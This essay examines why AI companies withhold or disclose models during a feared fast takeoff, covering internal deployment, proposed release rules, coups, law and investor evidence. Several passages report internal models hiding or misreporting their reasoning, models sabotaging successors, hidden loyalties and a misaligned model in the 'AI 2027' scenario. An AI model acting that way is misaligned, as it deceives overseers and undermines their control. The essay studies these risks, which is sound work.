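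These proposals would have opposite effects on takeoff. A company that stops training cannot produce a more capable successor, while one that keeps its best model to itself can use it to build the next. The public will also know less about how far AI has come if companies keep their best models to themselves. Some people outside the companies would require developers to release a model before using it internally.

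Keeping models internal would prevent customers from misusing them but would not prevent accidents like the one that alarmed Amodei. Mills reported that unreleased models had carried out the Hugging Face attack. The employees also feared losing control of the models. One researcher said that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, and others said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it. A company that used such a model to automate research would rely on it more heavily.

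Anthropic's spokesperson made a similar point in reply: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said that the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models, and also mentioned the pretraining delay, which Amodei announced six days later. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. That answers the worry about unsafe products, but the spokesperson did not say whether OpenAI would use its strongest models less in the meantime.

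### The cryptography findings

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI withheld technical details for a different reason. They said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and would not publish their methods, although they saw no immediate threat to the public. Nolan reported that rumours of an encryption breakthrough at Anthropic had been circulating since the weekend before Amodei's essay.

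This secrecy is meant to keep criminals and foreign intelligence services from using the weaknesses to read private messages or forge digital signatures. That danger would be the same if AI never improved again. Withholding the findings does not slow self-improvement, since both companies can still use the models that made them.

The case is closer to a software flaw than to an idea that might start a takeoff, because a remedy exists. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and both moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. Secrecy gives other organizations time to switch too, but only until somebody else finds the same weaknesses. That may not take long, because two companies found such weaknesses independently. Even after everyone has switched, publication could expose old messages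 that somebody has intercepted and stored.

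## Does a fast takeoff call for more disclosure instead of less?

Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses in cryptography before they told the public. Most people would probably accept keeping such weaknesses secret for a short time while others repair their systems. But some people who expect a fast takeoff oppose secrecy about an AI that can build its own successor. They argue that takeoff could happen inside one company, and that secrecy would leave a handful of people to judge the danger and hold the power.

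### Kokotajlo's change of mind

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2019 model showed how a project could get ahead by keeping its discoveries to itself, used to oppose openness about AGI. He thought openness would intensify the race, and that somebody who neglected safety or wanted power would win. He reversed his position in April 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*.

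Kokotajlo guessed that leading companies usually had a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it. He expected them to keep AGI secret for longer, while using it to automate their research. Their leaders would fear a public backlash and faster competition, and might privately fear being shut down. The Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress partly because they worried about losing their funding.

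A delay in disclosure hides more progress when AI improves faster. If AI made research ten times as fast, three to nine months of secrecy would conceal progress that used to take 2.5 to 7.5 years.

Kokotajlo thought this secrecy would make a fatal mistake more likely. Only a few dozen people would be working out whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. For example, researchers might propose retraining the AI so that people could monitor its thoughts, which would take time and money and make the AI less capable. A group in a hurry could decide that the AI was probably fine and skip the retraining. He thought the people in charge would most likely end up with a superhuman AI that they wrongly believed had the goals they intended.

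He did not think telling the White House would solve this. A company has a selfish reason to inform the president early, because a president who already supports the project will see a whistleblower as a traitor. The White House would also hesitate to consult many outside experts, since any of them could leak.

He also worried that even if the AI obeyed its makers, they could use it to take over the government. They wouldn't have to start out with bad intentions. For example, they might fear prosecution for earlier reckless decisions and ask the AI how to avoid it.

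Kokotajlo gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, he had come to think that rivals would race about as hard as they could whether or not a company announced its progress, and that the Chinese government would find out anyway. (The Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project while it was still secret from Congress.) Second, he had previously believed that the best protection against tyranny was for good people to build AGI first, but now thought that even good people would be tempted to abuse so much power.

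Kokotajlo still expected a fast takeoff, although his opinion of the leading developers and their rivals had changed. In a November 2026 debate with the researcher Ege Erdil on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gave about 20% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Kokotajlo's belief in a fast takeoff was therefore compatible with both secrecy and disclosure.

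### How a secret takeoff might go

Kokotajlo, Alexander, Lifland and two others described a secret takeoff in the scenario "AI 2027", also published in April 2025. A fictional company, OpenBrain, finishes a model, Agent-2, early in 2027. OpenBrain says it is withholding the model because it is dangerous, but mainly wants to use it for research. Chinese spies soon steal the weights. In July, OpenBrain sells a smaller version of its next model, and by September its researchers have Agent-4, which makes a year's worth of progress on algorithms every week. The public learns about Agent-4 in October, when a whistleblower leaks a memo saying that it may be misaligned.

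In this story, secrecy keeps the public uninformed but does not stop China from getting the weights. That fits Kokotajlo's argument, although a scenario is not evidence that events would happen this way.

One commenter on *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought that a secret explosion would require a discontinuous jump, and expected so much competition that one isolated group would find it hard to get far ahead. The point about competition is stronger, because a steep but continuous rise can also stay secret as long as the company's announcements lag behind its research. If several companies reach self-improvement together, none may dominate, but a few boards and their governments would still make the decisions.

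### Internal deployment and coups

Many companies' safety policies concentrated on tests before public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that such tests were not enough, because an AI can cause harm while its developer is still the only user. Crash tests work for cars because a car mainly endangers people after it is sold.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined how AI companies use their own models internally in its 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors*. Apollo's *Our current governance efforts* describes the subject as important and neglected. The report describes two main dangers. A company might let a misaligned AI work on its successors, which could inherit the misalignment or make it worse. A company might also gain enormous power before anyone outside noticed. Apollo recommended that companies test models before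 using them internally, limit what staff can do with them, and tell selected outsiders, including government, about that use.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the danger of concentrated power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have usually needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, so those people could stop a coup by refusing. AI could replace them. Davidson and colleagues described three ways in which this might help a small group:

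- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them.
- Somebody could train a hidden loyalty into an AI, which might pass it on to the systems it helps to build.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

A fast takeoff makes exclusive access more dangerous, because a lead of a few months can then mean having much more capable AI. Davidson and colleagues wanted developers to publish the rules their AI follows, let outsiders check the AI for hidden loyalties, and give several independent institutions access to powerful systems. They also wanted strong security, which rules out releasing a frontier model's weights publicly.

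Wider access can also help people outside government seize power. *Mythos and AI enabled coups*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that hacking abilities like those of Mythos will spread to other developers and eventually to open models. A smaller group could then disrupt a country's digital infrastructure at a critical moment. This danger comes from many groups having some ability, whereas Davidson and colleagues worried mostly about one group having far more than everyone else. Giving police forces, courts and security companies access first could reduce both dangers, provided they were not part of the plot.

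### Patel's 90 days

On 2 December 2026, two days after Amodei proposed a waiting period, Patel (2026) proposed adding a condition in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*. Under this industry-wide rule, nobody could use a model to build its successor until the public had used it for at least 90 days.

Under Patel's rule, companies could keep their weights private and take time to add safeguards before releasing a model. Anthropic could have used Mythos in its research only after Fable, the version with stronger safeguards, had been available for 90 days. The public version could refuse to help with frontier AI research, so that foreign developers could not use it for self-improvement during those 90 days.

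His main argument was that building the next AI is the most dangerous use of a model, so a company that does not trust a model with the public should not trust it with this work. He compared a company that does so anyway to someone who thinks a pit bull is too dangerous for the park but leaves it at home with a baby. He also thought that using a model for self-improvement requires solving all the problems of a public release anyway. If a company's monitoring cannot catch a model helping a customer with a biological weapon, he argued, it cannot be trusted to catch a swarm of agents corrupting the next model's training data.

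The part about monitoring is fairly persuasive, but the risks of public release and internal use overlap only partly. A public model has to withstand millions of strangers, some of whom will try to trick it into giving dangerous help, while a company's own researchers are few and identifiable. An honest model that a determined criminal can fool might therefore be unsafe to release but reasonably safe to use internally. The reverse is also possible, because a filter that blocks questions about viruses doesn't stop a model from sabotaging its successor.

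Patel expected companies to keep a growing share of their progress to themselves. Preparing a model for the public takes legal work, safeguards and extra training in things like slide design, none of which helps a company automate research. Each release might also bring a political backlash as AI took over more jobs. And a company could expect to earn much more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling today's models. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes figures that Patel took from a leaked letter by Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner's investment fund. According to the letter, Anthropic had come to account for about a third of all use of Claude, up from under 10% in the first half of 2026. By the letter's estimate, training, experiments and this internal use took more than 70% of the company's computing power.

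Like Kokotajlo, Patel argued for openness while expecting a fast takeoff. Earlier in 2026 he would have guessed that superintelligence was most of a decade away. By 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected automated AI research to compress so much progress into one year that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. He proposed the 90-day rule less than three weeks later.

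Jeremy Howard had a similar purpose in June when he proposed that the leading lab share its best model and not use it for frontier research. He said this would avoid "a dangerous power imbalance" (quoted in Willison, 2026). But he wanted to open self-improvement to as many people as possible, not slow it down.

### What would public use teach?

Patel hoped that public use would alert governments and help developers improve alignment. It could reveal rare faults. If a fault appears once in every 10 million conversations, a company that tests 100,000 has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but a billion public conversations would contain about 100 examples.

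If the fault appears only when a model is training its successor, public use would produce no examples. Patel is willing to let public models refuse frontier AI research, which makes this problem worse because customers would then never try the most dangerous use. AdamYedidia found most of the essay convincing but doubted that a period of public use without incidents would show that a model was safe for self-improvement. The model might also behave differently with Anthropic's or OpenAI's own researchers, who can use it without some of the public safeguards.

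If companies disclosed more, the public would learn more reliably how capable AI had become. People can only infer this from the results that companies choose to announce. Mills reported that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but a government can learn little from that about how well the same model could hack or do office work.

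### Whom would release help, and how could the rule fail?

Customers, smaller companies and outside researchers would gain access to something close to the best AI, but so would criminals. Patel responds that companies should hold a dangerous model back until its safeguards are ready, and not use it to build another model in the meantime.

Patel's rule would slow a company down more than Amodei's 90-day wait. Suppose a company can build a new generation in 30 days but needs 60 days to prepare it for release. With Amodei's wait, each generation takes 120 days if the safety work happens during the wait. With Patel's rule, each takes 180 days, six times as long as with no rule.

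Patel's rule could lead companies to release models too early. A company that prepares safeguards slowly today mostly loses sales, but under the rule it would also lose time in the race to build the next model. A company could also technically comply by charging a price that almost nobody would pay. A law would need to define what counts as public use, and a regulator would need the power to reject poor safeguards.

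Competitors would also gain, because they could train their own models on the released model's answers. Instructing the model to refuse questions about AI research would not prevent this, and withdrawing the product later would not remove answers that others had already saved. If a foreign developer was six months behind and not bound by the rule, a 90-day wait would use up about half the leader's lead, even without any copying.

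The cryptography findings are a difficult case. If Anthropic and OpenAI had released the models that found the weaknesses, customers might have found the same weaknesses before anybody switched to safer encryption. Patel's rule would allow the companies to keep such models private, but they would have to stop using them to build other models, while a rival not bound by the rule could continue. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #197* that unexpected abilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models were not far ahead. On that view, it helps if a fairly responsible company finds a dangerous ability first and has time to warn others.

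### The case against releasing weights

Publishing a model's weights would give outsiders the most and leave a company with the least control. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. They wrote that open weights increase the risk that somebody will use AI to make a biological weapon or attack infrastructure. Comparing advanced AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technology, they argued that all countries, even rivals, have an interest in keeping it from terrorists and small pariah states. They argued that states should therefore track advanced chips and protect the weights of the most capable models, much as they guard uranium.

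Like other arguments about misuse, this one applies even if takeoff is slow, and it is weaker when terrorists could download a similar model instead. Wang later became chief AI officer of Meta, which has since released model weights.

Hendrycks and colleagues favoured some secrecy, but they also recommended that states be able to see into each other's data centres. They expected a state that saw a rival heading for AI dominance to sabotage the project, by hacking it or even attacking its data centres. They called this threat Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and thought it could deter a race as nuclear weapons deter war. They meant the visibility to keep this deterrent stable, because a state that can check what its rival is doing has less reason to attack on a false suspicion. Such checks matter more if takeoff could be over in months.

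### Disclosure without release

Kokotajlo's own proposal lies between a secret project and open weights. He wanted chief executives to promise that they would not train AGI in secret. Once their models reached certain scores, companies would:

- publish their best internal results on every important test of ability
- give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to all models in internal use
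- publish a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that a system is safe enough, and keep it up to date
- let employees criticize the safety case in public without permission.

He thought this could put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the safety case and the models. He accepted that some bad actors would learn about new abilities sooner, but he thought the most capable foreign rivals would already know about them, so the harm would be smaller than companies would claim.

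Outside access on this scale is also risky, because at least one of the 10,000 researchers would almost certainly be willing to misuse the model or copy its answers, even though none of them would have the weights. A company could reduce this risk by letting fewer people use the model while sharing its test results more widely.

Embedded evaluators involve far fewer outsiders, and they can see methods that a company would never publish. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with them, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated similar steps across the industry. He also welcomed American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

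Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubted that this would work without government. Bank supervisors have power because the law requires banks to admit them. Anthropic advertised entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators paid much less would be tempted to apply for one, and matching that salary would probably require the industry's money. Karpf compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud the accounting firm failed to expose.

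METR's report on Anthropic partly supports each side. It gave outsiders an estimate of how much faster the company was improving its models, which they could not have made themselves. But Anthropic commissioned the report and then redacted most of the best evidence. Salvaggio (2026) pointed out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the company was about to sell shares and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A regulator with legal powers could at least see the full evidence, and would not have to ask Anthropic which parts it could repeat.

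### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is one of the few laws to mention internal use of AI models. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. The EU's AI Act sets legal duties, and companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

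| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | A company must publish how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that one evades oversight | A company must describe how it has used a model, and expects to use it, in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models |
| Who gets the details | The state's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of the risk assessments, normally every three months | The EU's AI Office receives a report, normally by the time the model goes on the market |
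| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

California's rules apply to a model before its release, as METR and Apollo wanted. But the law lets companies propose a different reporting schedule, and it exempts the summaries they submit from public records requests. Officials may therefore learn about a danger while voters and outside scientists do not. This is less secretive than Kokotajlo's scenario, because a state agency receives the information, not only the White House, but it does not involve the thousands of critics he wanted.

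The European rules depend more on sales. A company must notify the European Commission once it knows a model will pass a threshold of computing power, which can be before training ends. But the AI Act mainly covers models on the EU market. According to its preamble, its rules for these models should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company that keeps its best model for research might argue that it doesn't have to report on that model at all.

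Neither set of rules requires a company to tell the public that an unreleased model is building the next one, or to wait before letting it do so. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

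## Do takeoff beliefs explain the decisions better than money, rivalry or misuse?

Takeoff beliefs are not a better explanation than money, rivalry or fear of misuse for most of the decisions in the table below. The five tests are whether the people who decided cited takeoff at the time, whether they cited it in private, whether the policy changed when their beliefs did, whether they kept the policy when it put them at a disadvantage, and whether another motive predicts the same decision.

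| Decision | Stated view of takeoff | Act | Strongest rival motive | Does belief about takeoff explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015–16 | None at the launch. Sutskever later accepted that openness would be dangerous in a hard takeoff | Promised openness, and planned privately to share less later | Recruiting researchers | Poorly. Takeoff came up after the launch and did not change the policy |
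| GPT-2, 2019 | None at the time. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had expected a sudden AGI | Withheld the full model for nine months | Fear of misuse | Very poorly. The explanation came six years late |
| MIRI, 2018 | Not discussed in its reasons | Kept most research private | Protecting researchers' time and concentration | Possibly. MIRI had nothing to sell, but it cited dangerous ideas, not speed |
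| GPT-4, 2023 | A gradual transition is safer | Sold access and withheld the design | Competition | Very poorly. Gradual progress weakens the safety case for hiding methods |
| Meta, 2024–26 | Moved from doubting a sudden jump to expecting self-improvement | Released weights, closed some models, then released more | Competition | Poorly. The policy did not follow the belief |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | A fast takeoff is more plausible than before | Released the weights of two models below the frontier | Competition from DeepSeek | Poorly. The belief gave a reason to withhold |
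| Mythos Preview, 2026 | AI might be one or two years from building its successors | Withheld the model from the public and used it internally | Fear of misuse | Very poorly. Anthropic's own researchers kept using it to build AI |
| Anthropic's delay, 2026 | Self-improvement is already speeding up AI | Postponed pretraining and adopted a 14-day wait | Reputation | Fairly well. The belief changed first, though the cost is small so far |

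Fear of misuse best explains GPT-2 and Mythos Preview. Competition for staff or customers best explains OpenAI's launch, GPT-4, Meta's changes and gpt-oss.

The tests may underrate beliefs that people kept to themselves. Only OpenAI's early years left a large private record, which outsiders can read mainly because Musk sued. In the other cases, a lab that expected a fast takeoff might have avoided saying so. Beliefs can also affect decisions indirectly. Fear that one company would own an AI far more powerful than any other helped lead to OpenAI's founding, even though recruitment better explains why it published.

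### What do investors expect from open models?

Companies have a financial reason to care about openness if it changes who profits from AI. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) looked for signs of this in bond yields, the yearly returns investors get for lending. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone, so either expectation should raise long-term yields.

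An earlier study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that US yields fell around the release of leading models, nearly all of them closed. Björkegren added more open models, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open releases between late 2022 and 2025, and tracked yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. These periods overlap, with a typical trading day falling within about two of them, so Björkegren used a regression, a statistical method that can estimate the separate effect of each kind of release.

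| 30-year US government bonds | Yield around closed releases | Yield around open releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Down 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points | Up 0.11 to 0.15 | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| Protected against inflation | Down 0.07 to 0.10 | Up 0.07 to 0.09 | 0.15 to 0.18 |

A change of 0.15 percentage points in the yield moves the price of an ordinary 30-year bond by about 2.5%. The evidence for the fall around closed releases is stronger than the evidence for the rise around open ones, which was not clearly distinguishable from chance in some versions of the analysis. When Björkegren pooled all 47 releases, the effects roughly cancelled out.

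Whether the weights were open mattered more than how well the model performed, how close it was to the frontier, or whether forecasters had changed their expected date for AGI around the release. Investors therefore do not seem to have been reacting mainly to news that AGI was closer, although these comparisons are imprecise.

One possible explanation is that open models allow many more firms to build their own AI with borrowed money, whereas large technology companies can pay for their investments from profits. If open models also take business from the large companies, those companies' shares should do worse around open releases than around closed ones. The shares of Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all did worse around open releases in 2023 and 2024, but the estimates are noisy, and the pattern reverses slightly for Google and Amazon in the full sample. The benefit to customers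 is clearer, since Björkegren cites two papers that found open models 70 to 90% cheaper to use than equally capable closed ones.

That price difference gives closed developers an obvious reason to keep their weights private, but we can't conclude from it that this reason decided any particular case. The bond results reflect investors' expectations, not developers' motives, and the release dates may have coincided with other news. The results also fit opposite views of openness. Yields would rise whether investors shared Zuckerberg's hope that open models will spread wealth or Alexander's fear that they could cause a catastrophe.

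### Are companies disclosing less?

A lab that withheld information because it feared takeoff would hide its methods, but it would have no reason to hide facts that don't help anyone build AI. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclose about their main models, including data, computing power, risks and effects on society. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while Musk's xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

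Some of the fall may have occurred because the researchers changed some of the index's questions and scored several companies for the first time. During the earlier rise, the eight companies that the researchers scored in both 2023 and 2024 improved by an average of 19 points, but OpenAI improved by only 1.

Transparency fell as several companies began to take self-improvement more seriously, but also as competition increased, so the timing does not favour either explanation. The companies' omissions are more informative. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, all 13 companies disclosed little or nothing about the environmental or societal impact of their models. Energy figures might reveal how much computing power a lab has, but data on how a chatbot affects its users would not help a careless rival build AGI or a criminal build a weapon. A wish to avoid bad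 publicity or save effort better explains why companies withheld that data.

Stanford HAI concluded that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it, and less on industry-wide incentives. But a company's customers also seem to matter, and commercial pressure may sometimes make a company more open. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* compares four companies that sell to businesses with nine that sell wholly or partly to consumers. The four scored about five times as many points on average as the nine for transparency about what goes into building a model. Business customers such as banks may insist on knowing where a model's training data came from. The groups are small, though, so one unusual company such as IBM could account for much of the difference.

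### How much time does withholding buy?

Withholding a model's weights matters less if people can soon download something as good. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, Epoch took the best open model and counted back to the last date when the leading model was not clearly better. The gap was six months under a stricter rule that required the open model to score higher than the older closed one. Epoch's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

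The true gap between open and closed models may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed labs do not always release their best models. The gap also varies by subject. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October 2026.

A lab that fears hackers and a lab that fears competitors would both like the gap to be longer, so its size can't be used to tell which fear is stronger. It can help show whether a safety reason was realistic. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, says Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April to give defenders a head start. A gap of six to seven months would have given them until October or November.

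On 29 October Epoch reported that GLM 5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The danger Anthropic had identified was therefore real. A few months' warning was useful for repairing software, but would not help stop a takeoff that began inside Anthropic.

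### The hidden reasoning of o1-preview

OpenAI's decision to hide the reasoning text of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, is unusual because one of the people responsible later ranked the motives. In his September 2026 essay, Pachocki wrote that monitoring, rather than preventing copying, had "explicitly been the bigger priority for us throughout development".

OpenAI's launch announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), neither confirms nor contradicts this ranking. OpenAI said it hid the model's reasoning after weighing several factors, including users' experience, competitive advantage and the chance to monitor the model. It explained monitoring at greatest length but did not rank the three. It also said it did not want users to see reasoning that might be "unaligned", so it may have wanted to avoid embarrassment as well as copying.

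Secrecy was useful because OpenAI had a rule against training its models to make their reasoning look acceptable, and an outsider could check whether it kept that rule. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning text of some released models during training, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss in its ability to monitor them but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The disclosure supports Pachocki's explanation a little, since a company that cared only about preventing copying would have little reason to look for such mistakes or report them.

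It would also help to find something a company would be willing to do if it had one motive but not the other. A company worried mainly about copying could publish a few dozen randomly chosen examples of its model's reasoning, because so few would be of little use for training a rival model. A company worried mainly about monitoring might refuse, because even a few alarming examples could create pressure to clean up the text, but it could let independent auditors read as much as they wanted under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI published o1-preview's reasoning on several problems at launch, but it chose the examples itself, so they are not a good test.

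OpenAI's future choices may provide another test. If its models' reasoning text stops being useful for monitoring and OpenAI still hides it, fear that competitors will copy it will become the more likely reason. Hiding the text did not hold competitors back for long, since DeepSeek released R1 about four months after o1-preview. Design documents from 2023 and 2024 would be better evidence than any of these tests, if a court or an embedded evaluator could see them.

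Even if Pachocki's ranking is right, it does not show that a belief about takeoff speed guided the decision. A developer would want to monitor a model for deception whether AI was improving quickly or slowly.

### Safety as a cover for business

Cynics think AI companies use safety to justify secrecy they would have chosen anyway for money. The timing supports them. OpenAI released the code and weights of its first language model, GPT-1. Björkegren recounts that some observers noticed the industry became secretive around the time its models became economically useful.

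Meta's openness also began before its leaders had fully explained it. In February 2023 the company offered the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers and officials. The weights leaked to the public a week later, and Meta at first tried to have the copies taken down. That July it released Llama 2 for anyone to download, a year before Zuckerberg published his letter making the case for open source.

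Critics have also questioned the timing of Anthropic's warnings. The company published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June 2026, days after it had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Investors can read a warning that a company's models may soon build their own successors as a sign that the models are powerful. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big AI companies were all jumping on a "hype train" about self-improvement, according to Scientific American. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its delay in November.

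This timing is suggestive, but Anthropic raised money, prepared to sell shares and released several models in 2026, so almost any warning that year would have been close to a commercial event. The cynical explanation is also hard to disprove, because if the shares had fallen, a cynic could have said that Anthropic was seeking rules that would burden its competitors.

Self-interest is least convincing as an explanation for MIRI's secrecy, because MIRI had no product to protect, and for a lab's limits on its own research. Anthropic could have got similar publicity by delaying a release while its researchers worked at full speed, so a wish for publicity would not by itself explain limits on their work.

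### Mixed motives

A more charitable explanation is that developers often had several motives for the same decision. Sutskever cited both competition and safety to explain the secrecy around GPT-4, and OpenAI did the same for o1-preview. If safety had been only a pretext, they would have had little reason to mention competition.

Amodei has tried to make safety and commercial interest coincide. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He wrote that after a few people do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, safety should help a company recruit, and benefiting from it is not a sign of bad faith.

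Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked this idea but warned that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice that mattered little to them. Other companies may then overestimate the practice's importance.

An organization can sincerely hold mixed motives and still fail to act on some of them when they conflict. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" many times for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz judged that the company sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes does not. In his September essay, Amodei preferred to avoid the conflict through coordinated pacing, which he wrote would give developers time for alignment "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

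### When belief and interest conflicted

To separate belief from interest, it is necessary to look at decisions where they favoured different acts. There are only a few.

| Decision | What the stated belief favoured | What interest favoured | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research, 2018 | Keeping dangerous ideas private | Publishing to attract staff, donors and useful criticism | MIRI kept most of its research private |
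| The first Claude, 2022 | Withholding it to avoid speeding up the race | Releasing it to win customers | Anthropic withheld it until similar models were on sale |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | More caution, because a fast takeoff seemed more plausible | Releasing weights to keep developers from leaving | OpenAI released the weights |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, February 2026 | Keeping the promise | Keeping up with competitors | Anthropic dropped the promise |
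| OpenAI's research priorities, 2026 | Not greatly accelerating AI research | Staying at the frontier | OpenAI directed its research towards self-improvement |
| Anthropic's own use of new models, November 2026 | Waiting before using them to build others | Using them immediately | Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait |

Some of these conflicts are weaker than others. Altman's belief gave him only a weak reason to withhold gpt-oss, because the models were below the frontier. Anthropic could argue that dropping its promise to pause served safety, since a careful company that falls behind has less influence. But a company could use that argument to defend almost any decision to keep up with a competitor.

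Organizations followed their beliefs over their interests in three of the six cases, but beliefs about takeoff speed were clearly the reason in only one, Anthropic's 14-day wait. In the other two, MIRI worried about dangerous ideas, and Anthropic withheld the first Claude to avoid intensifying the race. Withholding Claude turned out to be expensive, although Anthropic could not have known in spring 2022 how popular ChatGPT would become. In the three cases where companies followed their interests, they already knew that competitors were close.

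The wait slows Anthropic much less than a long pause would. A company that trained four frontier models a year would wait a total of 56 days, or about 15% of the year. If Anthropic extended its pretraining delay beyond January even after a competitor moved ahead, that would be much stronger evidence that its belief about takeoff was guiding its decisions.
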